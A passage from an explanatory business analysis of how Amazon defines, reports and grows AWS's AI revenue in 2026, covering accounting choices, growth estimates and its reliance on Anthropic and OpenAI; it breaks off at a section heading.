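Jassy's letter gives no reason for the timing, so any explanation is an inference. The most obvious is pressure from investors, since Reuters reported that Amazon's $200 billion spending plan had "spooked investors" in February. But investors had also been worried in July 2025, when Nowak asked his question, and Amazon gave no figure then. By April, Amazon's planned spending had grown. In October 2025 it expected to spend about $125 billion that year, and the plan for 2026 was 60% higher.

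Competition probably explains why Amazon went so long without publishing a figure better than it explains why Amazon chose April 2026. Microsoft announced a $13 billion AI run rate in January 2025, and Amazon published its own more than 14 months later. If AWS's AI revenue at least doubled each year, as Jassy's earlier statements suggest, its run rate was at most about $7.5 billion when Microsoft announced its figure. The two companies may not count the same things, but Amazon would have looked far behind in headlines.

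By April 2026, AI accounted for about a tenth of AWS revenue, a share Jassy could no longer have called "relatively small". The figure was now large enough to help Amazon's case, which probably made the company willing to publish it, and the reaction to the spending plan made publishing it urgent. Amazon had made a similar change with its chips shortly before. Jassy described Trainium2 as a "multi-billion-dollar business" in October 2025, and in February 2026 Amazon gave a run rate of more than $10 billion for its chips as a whole.

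Releasing the figure in a letter may also have mattered, because analysts had to wait almost three weeks to ask Jassy about it in public. On an earnings call, they could have asked immediately. His statement in the April 29 earnings press release, Amazon (2026), gave AWS's growth rate and the chips run rate but left out the AI figure.

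## What does AWS count as AI revenue?

Amazon has published a total for AWS's AI revenue but has not listed what it includes. Its executives' wording suggests that the total covers machines with AI chips, tools for building models, the use of finished models, and AI agents. It probably leaves out the ordinary storage and computing that AI customers also buy. Amazon has not confirmed any of this. The total could change a great deal depending on Amazon's choices, including how it records sales of other companies' models.

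### What do AI customers buy?

The closest thing to a breakdown is Jassy's list of AI products in the April letter, but the list doesn't include prices or sales for each product. The table covers the main ones.

| Product | What the customer gets | How AWS usually charges |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 with Nvidia or Trainium chips | A whole machine, on which the customer runs its own software | By running time, with discounts for long commitments |
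| SageMaker | Tools for building, training and running the customer's own models | Mostly by the machines' running time |
| Bedrock | Finished models from Amazon and other developers | Mostly by the token |
| AgentCore | A managed place to run AI agents | By the computing and memory the agents use |
| Kiro | An agent that writes software | Monthly subscription with a usage allowance |
| Transform | An agent that updates old software and moves it to AWS | Main features free at launch, with charges for some custom work |
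| Quick | An assistant for office work | Monthly subscription per user, plus some usage charges |

EC2 is the most basic of these. One large machine holds eight Nvidia chips or sixteen of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the customer pays for as long as it keeps the machine, even if the chips sit idle. AI developers rent computing like this in bulk. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years, according to Fortune (2026). Rent from Trainium machines probably counts toward both the AI total and Amazon's separate chips total, so adding the two would count it twice.

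Bedrock customers send text to a model and pay for the input and output tokens, without managing any servers. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A request with 2,500 tokens of instructions and documents and a 500-token answer would cost 1.5 cents, split evenly between input and output. Three million such requests a month would cost $45,000.

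Amazon has published growth figures for its agent products but no dollar figures, so some of them may still be small businesses. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of developers using Kiro more than doubled, and use by large companies rose nearly tenfold. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records Jassy saying that customers had downloaded Strands, AWS's kit for building agents, more than 25 million times. Strands is free, so AWS earns nothing from a download until the finished agent uses paid services. Millward reported that by October tens of thousands of customers were using AgentCore, and that they had deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined.

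### Does the total include ordinary computing?

An AI application needs other cloud services besides a model. A customer-service assistant, for instance, needs a database to look up orders, storage for its conversations and hosting for the website it appears on. AWS could count the revenue from all of these services as AI revenue, since the customer might not have bought them otherwise.

Amazon's wording suggests that its AI revenue figure excludes ordinary cloud services bought for AI projects. In the letter, Jassy called the other services that AI customers buy "non-AI services". On the April earnings call, Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, attributed AWS's growth to "both core and AI services" and said that customers who spent more on AI also bought more from the core, Amazon's word for the older cloud business. These statements would make little sense if Amazon counted ordinary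 services bought for AI projects as AI.

Revenue from agents and from *post-training*, the stage in which developers refine a model after its first round of training, is harder to classify because both use many ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Jassy said on the same call that post-training and agents' use of tools led to "a lot of core growth", so revenue from those processors seems to fall outside the AI total. For example, Amazon announced that Meta's order for tens of millions of Graviton cores would support Meta's AI agents, but Graviton is a general-purpose processor, so by Jassy's wording the revenue would probably be core.

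Sorting revenue by type of chip would be the easiest method for AWS, but it would be inexact because customers also rent Nvidia machines to render films or simulate the weather, and some run small AI models on ordinary processors. AWS doesn't always know what customers are doing with the machines they rent.

If Amazon does exclude ordinary services, the $15 billion understates how much business AI brought to AWS. But a wider definition could include spending that AI didn't cause, since a company that adds a chatbot to an existing website was already paying for the website's database.

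### Do older machine-learning services count?

AWS sold AI well before ChatGPT. It launched Rekognition, which identifies objects and faces in images, in 2016 and SageMaker in 2017. Banks and shops used services like these to detect fraud or recommend products.

Jassy names SageMaker first in his list of AI products, so its revenue is probably in the total. Some of that revenue would come from customers doing the same work as in 2019. It is also unclear whether the total includes data analytics, because AWS extended the SageMaker name to cover it in December 2024 and renamed the original service SageMaker AI.

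Including older services such as SageMaker and Rekognition would weaken Jassy's comparison of AI revenue with AWS's revenue three years after its launch, because those services gave the AI total several years' head start, while AWS started from nothing in 2006. Including them probably has only a modest effect on the $15 billion. AI revenue was at least doubling every year, so older products that grew more slowly would have shrunk as a share of the total.

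### What about Amazon's own AI?

Amazon is a heavy user of AWS. Its shopping assistant and the Alexa+ voice assistant need AI computing, and Jassy referred to Trainium's "external and internal customers" on the April call. If AWS charged the rest of Amazon for that computing and counted the charges as AI revenue, part of the $15 billion would be payments from Amazon to itself.

AWS's reported sales do not include charges to Amazon's other two segments. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported sales of $104.1 billion in North America, $39.8 billion in its International segment and $37.6 billion at AWS. These add up to $181.5 billion, the company's total. If the AWS figure had included sales to the other segments, Amazon would have had to subtract them to reach that total.

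If the AI figure is part of AWS's reported sales, as the phrase "AWS's AI revenue" suggests, it should also exclude internal use. In a July statement from Amazon, Jassy wrote more loosely of "our AI and Chips businesses", but the sentence was about AWS's growth, so he probably meant the same thing.

### What about AI from the AWS Marketplace?

The AWS Marketplace is an online store where other companies sell software to AWS's customers, who pay for it through their AWS bill. A business might pay $1,000 a month there for an AI tool that reviews contracts. The tool's maker gets most of the money, and AWS keeps a fee.

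AWS might count its fee on an AI tool sold through AWS Marketplace as AI revenue, as Marketplace revenue with no AI label, or not separately at all. If the tool's maker runs it on Bedrock or on EC2 machines with AI chips, AWS also earns money from that usage, which would count as AI revenue however AWS classifies the fee. The fees are small compared with the sales that produce them, so how AWS counts them matters much less than how it counts models on Bedrock.

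### Gross or net?

Bedrock sells other companies' models. In the third quarter of 2026, it added models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, according to Amazon (2026). When a customer pays to use one of them, part of the money may go to its developer.

AWS could record this sale in two ways. Under *gross* recording, it counts the full $100 as revenue and the developer's share as a cost. Under *net* recording, it counts only the part it keeps as revenue. Suppose AWS keeps $16 and has $6 of its own costs. Its profit is $10 either way, but its revenue is $100 under gross recording and $16 under net.

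Amazon uses both methods for its online store. When it sells a $100 coat from its own stock, it records $100 in revenue. When an independent merchant sells the same coat on Amazon's website, Amazon records only the fees it charges the merchant.

Companies can't simply choose the method they prefer. Under the revenue standard, ASC 606, a seller is the *principal* if it controls the product or service before the customer receives it, and a principal records the gross amount. A seller that only arranges for someone else to provide the product is an *agent* and records the net amount. Where control is unclear, the standard gives three indicators:

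- who is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer ordered
- who bears the risk of unsold stock
- who sets the price

These tests are harder to apply to AI models than to physical goods such as coats. AWS supplies the machines behind Bedrock and bills customers, which suggests that AWS is the principal. But customers are paying mainly for what the model can do, and the model's developer may set the price. There is no inventory of tokens, but AWS takes a similar risk when it buys chips that customers might not use.

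Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes accounting professor Francine McKenna on the judgment involved in revenue accounting. She said two companies with the same business model can "come to a different conclusion" depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

### How does AWS record sales of Claude and GPT?

Amazon does not appear to have said how AWS records these sales. The best evidence comes from the accounts of the companies that make the models.

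Anthropic's case matters more for the April figure because its Claude models were already on Bedrock. In late September 2026, Reuters obtained Anthropic's confidential filing for a stock-market listing. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language article on the filing by 龙, reports that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 revenue, or about $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution, roughly 16 cents per dollar of those sales.

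Anthropic records the full amount of these sales as revenue. It argues that it is the principal because it sets the prices and is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI has told investors that this accounting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The 16-cent figure is at least consistent with other reporting. Deducting that share from 47% of Anthropic's sales would lower its total revenue by 7.6%, and a source told Axios that recording the sales net would lower it by about 6% to 10%.

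If Anthropic is right that it controls the service before the customer gets it, AWS should be the agent, since two companies can't both control the same service. AWS would then record about $16 in revenue for each $100 that a customer spends on Claude through Bedrock. This is the more likely treatment, but Amazon makes its own accounting judgment and could have reached a different one. The $16 is also an average for Amazon and Google together, so AWS's own share could be higher or lower.

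Net recording might reduce AWS's revenue by less than it seems to. The 16 cents is a distribution fee, which Anthropic lists among its sales and marketing costs. If AWS charges Anthropic separately for the chips that run Claude, it earns both that fee and computing rent from the same customer's $100, and both could count as AI revenue.

OpenAI seems to do the opposite of Anthropic. Semafor, citing The Information, reported that when a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts only its own 20-cent share. This implies that the cloud company is the principal and can record the whole dollar. But the report dates from March, before OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached Bedrock on April 28, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's older partnership with Microsoft than of its terms with AWS.

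GPT-5.4 also arrived too late to affect the first-quarter figure, but it could affect later ones. If AWS records sales of OpenAI's models gross and Anthropic's net, a customer who moves $100 of spending from Claude to GPT would raise AWS's recorded sales from $16 to $100 without spending any more. This excludes any rent Anthropic pays AWS for computing.

AWS can record the full price customers pay for Amazon's own Nova models as revenue. The same is probably true of many open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to run. AWS can host these and set its own price, although some developers may still be entitled to a share.

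### How much could the definition change the total?

A hypothetical company pays AWS $100,000 a month for a customer-service assistant. The assistant uses Claude through Bedrock to answer three million requests a month, at the 1.5 cents per request calculated above. It also uses Textract, a service older than ChatGPT that reads scanned documents.

| Part of the monthly bill | Customer pays | Narrow definition of AI | Wide definition of AI |
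|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| AgentCore | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Textract | $5,000 | – | $5,000 |
| Ordinary EC2 machines | $20,000 | – | $20,000 |
| Storage and databases | $15,000 | – | $15,000 |
| Networking and monitoring | $10,000 | – | $10,000 |
| **Total with Claude recorded gross** | **$100,000** | **$50,000** | **$100,000** |
| **Total with Claude recorded net, at 16%** | | **$12,200** | **$62,200** |

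AI revenue from this one customer could be anywhere from $12,200 to $100,000, depending on which defensible definition a company uses. Using the wide definition instead of the narrow one adds $50,000. Recording revenue net instead of gross subtracts $37,800, which is about three-quarters of AI revenue under the narrow definition.

The range for AWS as a whole must be smaller, because much of its AI revenue comes from customers that rent machines directly. AWS is clearly the principal in those rentals and records the full rent. The method matters most for companies like the one in the example, which use another developer's model and little other AI.

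### What did Amazon reveal later in 2026?

On the October earnings call, Jassy said that inference made up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, even though large companies were still early in using it. Inference means running finished models, as opposed to training new ones. The AI run rate had passed $25 billion in July, so inference was probably bringing in more than $12.5 billion a year by autumn.

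This makes the revenue look a little safer, because a developer can put off training its next model when money is short but needs inference for as long as people use its products. Jassy's statement covers more than Bedrock, though. An AI developer that rents EC2 machines to run its own chatbot is also buying inference, so the inference share doesn't show how much revenue came from ordinary businesses and how much from a few AI developers.

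Amazon has published several figures for Bedrock, on a different basis almost every time:

| Period | Customers | Spending | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | More than 100,000 companies | – | – |
| First quarter | More than 125,000, including almost 80% of the Fortune 100 | Up 170% from the previous quarter | More than in all earlier years combined |
| Second quarter | Hundreds of thousands | – | – |
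| Third quarter | – | By Fortune 500 companies, up nearly sevenfold in a year | Up nearly 17-fold in a year |

The April and July customer counts may not be comparable. In April, Jassy said 125,000 customers used Bedrock "expansively", which could leave out those who had barely tried it. Part of the jump to hundreds of thousands by July might come from including them.

The 170% rise means that spending on Bedrock multiplied by 2.7 in three months. AWS's total sales rose by only $2.0 billion in the same period. If AWS recorded all of the Bedrock spending as revenue and the rest of AWS did not shrink, Bedrock's sales rose by at most $2.0 billion, from about $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion. The true figures were probably much lower, because the rest of AWS was also growing.

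But Amazon said "customer spend", not revenue. If AWS counts only its own share of Claude sales as revenue, customers could have spent more than $3.2 billion on Bedrock in the quarter, with most of the money going to Anthropic.

Token counts are an even weaker guide to revenue. Fortune 500 spending grew nearly sevenfold in the year to the third quarter, while total token volume grew nearly 17-fold. If those companies were typical of Bedrock customers, the average price per token fell by almost 60%. They may not be typical, but a fall in the average price would not be surprising, because developers keep releasing cheaper models and customers can send simple tasks to small ones.

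Jassy also called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history, and predicted that it could one day be as large as EC2.

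## How fast is AWS's AI revenue growing, and how much of AWS's growth is it?

In his April letter, Jassy compared AI's growth with the early years of AWS. AWS had a run rate of $58 million three years after its commercial launch. Three years into "this AI wave", its AI revenue run rate was more than $15 billion, "nearly 260 times" as much ($15 billion divided by $58 million is 258.6). He repeated the comparison on the April 29 earnings call, according to MarketBeat's transcript.

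The ratio stays large after most reasonable corrections, but it is weak evidence of how good a business AI is. Amazon gave more useful evidence in July, when it raised its figure for AWS's AI run rate from $15 billion to more than $25 billion. On the simplest reading of the two figures, AI accounted for about half of AWS's growth between the first and second quarters of 2026.

### Does the "260 times" comparison hold up?

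The $58 million presumably comes from Amazon's internal records, since it predates Amazon's separate reporting of AWS. As a rough check, AWS's 2014 sales of $4.6 billion were 79 times as large. If the $58 million dates from 2009, AWS grew by an average of about 140% a year over the next five years, which is very fast but believable for a business that started so small.

Jassy did not say which year he meant, but it was probably 2009, because AWS launched in 2006. Thurrott's launch date of 2002 would put the $58 million in 2005, before AWS sold storage or computing.

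The three-year count for AI presumably starts with ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. If so, the middle of the first quarter of 2026 was about two and a half months past the three-year mark. If AI revenue was doubling every year, it would have been about $13 billion at exactly three years, or 224 times AWS's figure.

Adjusting for inflation lowers the ratio further. American consumer prices rose by roughly half between 2009 and early 2026, so $58 million in 2009 was worth about $87 million in 2026 money. But computing became much cheaper over those years, so a ratio based on the amount of computing sold would be higher than Jassy's.

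Choosing an earlier start date for AWS's AI business makes a much bigger difference. SageMaker launched in 2017, so AWS had been selling machine-learning tools for at least eight years by early 2026. AWS itself was eight years old in 2014.

| Version of the comparison | AI run rate | AWS figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Jassy gave it | $15 billion | $58 million | 259 |
| AI at exactly three years after ChatGPT | $13 billion | $58 million | 224 |
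| The same, with AWS's figure in 2026 money | $13 billion | $87 million | 149 |
| Both businesses at about eight years, with AI counted from SageMaker | $15 billion | $4.6 billion | 3 |

Counting from SageMaker's launch in 2017 is too harsh on Jassy, because the products that now bring in most of the AI revenue probably didn't exist then. Counting from ChatGPT's launch is reasonable, and it gives a ratio well over 100 even after the other corrections.

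A bigger weakness is that AWS was already very large when it began selling generative AI. In 2006 it had to find its first customers and persuade them to trust a retailer with their computing. By early 2024 it had a run rate of $100 billion, a large sales force and many contracts, and many customers already kept their data and applications there. The AI business therefore started with advantages that AWS lacked in 2006.

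Existing customers can't be the whole explanation, though, because AWS has sold them many other new services that grew far more slowly. Amazon Connect, its call-center service, passed a $1 billion run rate only in 2025. Lambda, which runs customers' code without a server for them to manage, has been on sale since 2014, and Millward reported in October 2026 that it had topped $1 billion. AI is a category of products, so it should be bigger than any single service, but it also grew faster than AWS as a whole, reaching $15 billion in little more than three years when AWS took more than eight.

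Jassy's comparison also leaves out what the growth cost. Amazon's capital spending was $43.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, most of it for AWS and generative AI. An investor comparing AI with early AWS would want to know how much revenue and profit each earned per dollar invested, which the 260 times figure doesn't show.

Jassy has since made a more relevant comparison, though without numbers. On the July earnings call he said AI's margins and returns were following those of the older cloud business at the same stage, and were "actually a little ahead". Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a Chinese translation, also records him saying that demand had grown more gradually in the first era of cloud computing. By October, according to Millward, he described AI's operating margins as "well ahead" of the older business's at a similar point. If Amazon published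 the margins behind these statements, they would be much better evidence than the sales ratio.

### What is Thurrott's objection?

Thurrott complained that AWS had reached the $15 billion run rate only once, in its best quarter ever for AI. He divided it by four to get about $3.75 billion of quarterly revenue and compared that with about $50 billion of spending, a quarter of the $200 billion plan. On those numbers, AWS took in 7.5 cents of AI revenue for every dollar Amazon spent.

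Some of this is unfair. Any business that grows every quarter will report a record every quarter. Amazon's actual capital spending in the quarter was $43.2 billion, and the yearly budget also covers robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio noted. Most capital spending pays for equipment that AWS will rent out later, so it isn't the cost of earning that quarter's revenue.

Still, Thurrott was right to convert the run rate back into a quarter's revenue, because readers in April could easily have mistaken $15 billion for a year's sales. Nobody outside Amazon could tell then whether AI revenue would keep rising. The best reply to his complaint about a single quarter came three months later.

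### How did the figure reach $25 billion?

On July 30, Amazon (2026) announced that AWS's AI business had exceeded a $25 billion run rate and was growing by triple-digit percentages a year. Jassy told an analyst on that day's call that the run rate was "well over $25 billion".

If both figures are close to the actual run rates, AI revenue grew about 67% in three months. If Amazon calculated both run rates from a full quarter's sales, AWS earned at least $10 billion in AI revenue in the first half of 2026.

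Growth over a full year is harder to work out because Amazon has published no dollar figure for 2025, but its vaguer statements give a rough range. Its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said in April that AI revenue was growing at a triple-digit percentage rate. If the run rate was $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, it was at most $7.5 billion a year earlier. Jassy's "multi-billion-dollar" description from April 2024 suggests that it was at least about $4 billion.

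If AI revenue then grew steadily from $4–7.5 billion to $15 billion, its run rate in the second quarter of 2025 would have been $5.6 billion to $8.9 billion. Reaching $25 billion a year later would mean growth of 180% to 350%.

Under the same assumptions, AWS would have earned between $14.6 billion and $15.8 billion in AI revenue in the twelve months to the end of June 2026. The $15 billion run rate, which Thurrott dismissed as one good quarter, had therefore probably become about a year's actual sales by then.

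On these assumptions, AI revenue grew 67% in the second quarter, compared with between 19% and 39% a quarter over the previous year. Bedrock was part of the reason for the faster growth. Amazon said that customers spent more on it in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined. First-quarter Bedrock spending was 2.7 times that of the quarter before, so the total for those two quarters was about 37% higher than first-quarter spending alone. Second-quarter spending was therefore at least 37% higher than first-quarter spending, and including the earlier quarters would raise that minimum.

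Some of the jump could have come from how Amazon calculated the figure. Amazon's April letter tied the $15 billion to the first quarter. Amazon listed the $25 billion among its achievements since the last earnings announcement, so it might be annualized revenue from June, or even July. If Amazon multiplied June's revenue by twelve, and growth was steady, the annualized figure for the whole second quarter would be about $22 billion, still 47% more than in the first quarter.

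Gross recording of sales of OpenAI's models, which arrived on Bedrock at the end of April, could also have added to the jump.

In October, Amazon reported an AWS run rate of $184 billion, but Jassy's statement in the release did not include an AI total, so July's figure appears to be the latest. AWS's total run rate rose by about $15 billion in the third quarter. If AI started from $25 billion and supplied half of that increase, its run rate would have reached roughly $33 billion. It could not have passed about $40 billion unless the rest of AWS shrank or AI was already well above $25 billion in the second quarter.

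### How fast is AWS as a whole growing?

AWS's sales were growing by about 18% a year in mid-2025. Growth rose to 20.2% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Amazon, and has risen every quarter since. In *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language report on the October call, 鲍 (2026) counts six straight quarters of faster growth.

| Quarter | AWS sales | Growth on a year earlier | Added since the previous quarter | AI run rate |
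|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | $2.6 billion | Not published |
| First quarter of 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | $2.0 billion | Over $15 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $42.2 billion | 37% | $4.6 billion | Over $25 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39% | $3.8 billion | – |

AWS's yearly growth rates suggest steady acceleration, but the amount it added each quarter was less regular. Jassy said AWS added about 80% more in the second quarter than in any earlier quarter. It then added less in the third quarter, even though its yearly growth rate rose.

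This happens because the yearly rate compares sales with those of a year before, so it includes the changes of all four quarters. AWS's sales rose by 5.6% from the previous quarter in the first quarter, 12.2% in the second and 9.0% in the third, so the third quarter's yearly rate still included the second quarter's jump. If sales kept growing at the third quarter's pace for a year, they would rise by about 41%.

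Bank of America analyst Justin Post asked in July whether the acceleration came from a lot of new capacity opening in the second quarter. Jassy agreed that AWS was adding a lot of capacity, but he also credited the range of its services, companies moving out of their own data centers, and the growth of AI. New capacity might well explain the timing. Even if demand grows steadily, a shortage can hold back sales for months, and sales can then rise suddenly when a large data center opens.

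### How much of that growth is AI?

AWS's quarterly sales rose by $4.6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, which added $18.4 billion to its run rate. AI's published run rate rose by $10 billion. AI therefore accounted for about 54% of the growth, although it made up about 15% of AWS's second-quarter sales.

This estimate is uncertain because Amazon said "over" both times, so $15 billion and $25 billion are both minimums, and the increase could be less than the $10 billion difference between them. For example, if the AI run rate in the first quarter was $17 billion, the increase to $25 billion was $8 billion. The table shows how much AI's share of AWS's growth could vary.

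| Assumption | First quarter | Second quarter | AI's increase | Share of AWS's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both published figures are exact | $15 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion | 54% |
| The April figure was well below the true one | $17 billion | $25 billion | $8 billion | 43% |
| The July figure was well below the true one | $15 billion | $28 billion | $13 billion | 71% |
| The July figure was June's revenue times twelve | $15 billion | $22 billion | $7 billion | 38% |

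Jassy said "well over $25 billion" but has not said anything similar about the $15 billion, which is a small reason to think that AI's share was above 54%. But the range is wide enough that people outside Amazon can say only that the share was about half, and even that assumes Amazon counted the same services both times.

Year-over-year comparisons are somewhat less noisy, but they rely on the 2025 estimates above. AWS's run rate rose by about $33 billion in the year to the first quarter. AI accounted for at least $7.5 billion of that, because its revenue at least doubled, to at least $15 billion. In the year to the second quarter, AWS's run rate rose by about $46 billion, from the $123 billion Jassy cited in a call covered by Fortune (2025).

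| Period | Rise in AWS's run rate | Estimated rise in AI's run rate | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to the first quarter of 2026 | $33 billion | $7.5 billion to $11 billion | 23% to 33% |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | $46 billion | $16 billion to $19 billion | 35% to 42% |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | $18 billion | $10 billion | 54% |

These estimates all treat $15 billion and $25 billion as exact, so the true shares could fall outside the ranges. AI supplied perhaps a quarter to a third of AWS's growth in the year to the first quarter, and its share then rose quickly. That rise is more reliable than the individual numbers.

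The rest of AWS also grew quickly. Excluding AI, AWS had a run rate of about $144 billion in the second quarter, roughly 22% to 26% more than a year earlier. That was faster than AWS as a whole, including AI, had grown in mid-2025. If AI revenue was well above $25 billion, the rest of AWS grew somewhat more slowly, but AI revenue would have to be around $30 billion or more to bring that growth down to 18%.

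So AI isn't hiding a stagnant cloud business. AWS's acceleration has come from both parts.

### Does AI bring in other cloud business?

Amazon argues that AI also drives some of core's growth, partly because post-training and agents need many ordinary processors. For example, when a developer refines a model by having it attempt thousands of programming tasks, those processors run each program and check the result. In July, Jassy added that customers need storage for the data their AI uses and databases that help a model find relevant documents.

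By October he was calling this a flywheel, according to Millward. In 鲍's account of the call, extra sales of ordinary computing, storage and networking pay for improvements to those services, and the improvements attract more customers.

Amazon's evidence is mostly a correlation, which Olsavsky described in April, between customers' spending on AI and their spending on core services. He expected the correlation to strengthen as companies moved more AI projects from testing into everyday use.

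That pattern could have other explanations. A company that is growing quickly, or moving all its computing to the cloud, will probably buy more of everything, including AI. To show that AI was the cause, Amazon would have to compare the later core spending of similar customers that did and did not adopt it. Amazon has the billing data to do this but has not described such a comparison on these calls.

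Some core growth is less directly connected to AI. In April, Jassy said that memory had become scarce and expensive, and that suppliers were putting their largest customers first. Companies that run their own data centers were struggling to get parts, which gave them another reason to move to AWS. The AI boom is a major cause of the memory shortage, so it may be pushing companies with no interest in AI to AWS. Unlike AI agents' need for processors, this source of growth could fade when memory becomes plentiful again.

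AI supplied about $10 billion, or 54%, of the $18.4 billion added to AWS's run rate in the second quarter, and the core business supplied the other $8.4 billion. If AI projects caused a quarter of the core increase, AI's total contribution would rise to 66%. That one-quarter share is an illustration, since Amazon hasn't published an estimate.

AI may also deserve less credit for AWS's growth because AWS is short of capacity, and electricity used for AI chips can't run ordinary servers. If AWS had sold less AI, it might have used some of that power to serve the core customers it was turning away, which would have replaced some of the lost growth. How much depends on how many core customers were waiting and how easily AWS could have changed its building plans to serve them.

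### Could AWS keep growing by 40% a year?

In October, Jassy projected that AWS's sales would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Amazon. He also expects AWS's yearly revenue to exceed $1 trillion within five to ten years.

Two years of 40% growth would take AWS's run rate from $184 billion to about $361 billion. Most of the increase would probably have to come from AI. Suppose AI was $33 billion of the run rate in the third quarter of 2026, as estimated above, and core was $151 billion. If core kept growing by 22% a year, it would reach about $225 billion after two years. AI would then have to supply the other $136 billion, about four times its starting level, so it would have to double each year.

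AI revenue has been growing at least that fast, but from a much smaller base. Doubling from $7.5 billion to $15 billion added $7.5 billion in annual sales, whereas in this example AI would have to add about $69 billion in the second year alone. If core growth slowed to 15% a year, AI revenue would need to reach about $161 billion instead of $136 billion.

The $1 trillion target is imprecise because the two ends of Jassy's five-to-ten-year range require very different growth. AWS would have to grow by about 40% a year to get there from $184 billion in five years. In ten years, 18% a year would be enough, which is about the rate that worried investors in the summer of 2025.

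## How much of the revenue comes from Anthropic and OpenAI?

Amazon has not disclosed how much of AWS's AI revenue comes from any single customer. Anthropic's later accounts suggest that it supplied between a quarter and two-thirds of the total in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI was a newer customer and probably supplied much less. Amazon is a large investor in both companies, so some of the money they pay AWS may originally have come from Amazon.

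### What have the companies agreed?

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and had invested $8 billion by the end of 2025. On April 20, 2026, eleven days after Jassy's letter, Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon invested another $5 billion that day and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, tied to "certain commercial milestones" that it did not describe. By the end of June, Amazon had invested a total of $18 billion and could still invest another $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

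OpenAI had made a similar agreement two months earlier. On February 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was expanding its $38 billion AWS cloud contract, signed in November 2025, by $100 billion over eight years and that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. GeekWire later wrote that Amazon was running "the same playbook" with both developers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $18 billion by June 2026, with up to $15 billion more available | $15 billion at first, and $35 billion more if certain conditions are met |
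| Cloud contract | At least $110 billion | $38 billion, expanded by $100 billion |
| Term | May 2026 to April 2036 | Eight years for the expansion |
| Trainium capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts |
| Timing of that capacity | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 | Starts ramping up in 2027 |

The $110 billion figure comes from Anthropic's autumn IPO filing. Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

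Amazon's investment in OpenAI depends on their cloud partnership. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, citing filings that GeekWire reviewed, reported that Amazon's $35 billion commitment ends if the companies end their collaboration agreement.

Amazon says it has more than $225 billion in customer revenue commitments for Trainium. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment and OpenAI's $100 billion expansion would make up 93% of that if both were entirely for Trainium. The true share is probably lower because Anthropic's contract also covers Graviton chips and OpenAI's may cover other computing, but the two developers probably still account for most of the total.

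### Which of these deals could affect the first quarter?

OpenAI's use of Trainium added nothing to the $15 billion run rate, or to July's $25 billion, because that use doesn't begin until 2027. OpenAI could still have contributed through its original contract. In its report on the expanded deal, Chain Store Age wrote that AWS had already been running OpenAI's core AI workloads.

If OpenAI paid the original $38 billion evenly over eight years, the term of the later expansion, it would pay $4.75 billion a year, or 32% of the $15 billion run rate. Its payments in the first quarter were probably well below that rate, because the contract was only a few months old and AWS has to install machines before it can charge for them.

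Anthropic's ten-year contract also began too late to affect the first quarter, but Anthropic was already a large customer. It worked with AWS on Project Rainier, a computing cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, and by April 20 it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips in total.

### How does Anthropic bring in revenue for AWS?

Anthropic rents machines from AWS to train its models and to run Claude for its own users. It also supplies the Claude models that AWS sells on Bedrock, where more than 100,000 customers use them.

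Anthropic's own spending on AWS and sales of Claude on Bedrock carry different risks. If Anthropic cut its spending, AWS would lose revenue from one very large customer. Bedrock's Claude sales come from many businesses, so AWS could lose a few of them without much effect. But those businesses might all leave, or switch to another model, if Claude fell behind its competitors.

Anthropic's role as a supplier probably accounts for the smaller part of the revenue. Anthropic's sales in the first quarter were $4.8 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). EconoTimes reported that 48% of its sales in the first half of the year came through cloud marketplaces. If the share was the same in the first quarter, customers bought about $2.3 billion of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined.

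At the 2025 average fee of 16 cents per dollar, the three cloud companies together would have kept about $370 million. Even if all of that had gone to AWS, it would have been only 10% of the $3.75 billion in quarterly AI revenue implied by the run rate. If AWS instead records the full price and handled, say, half of the $2.3 billion, Claude on Bedrock would have been about 31% of its AI revenue.

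Amazon also competes with Anthropic through its own Nova models. 龙 reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors about this mix of roles. Cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which might influence how they allocate computing capacity and which models they promote.

### How much does Anthropic spend on AWS?

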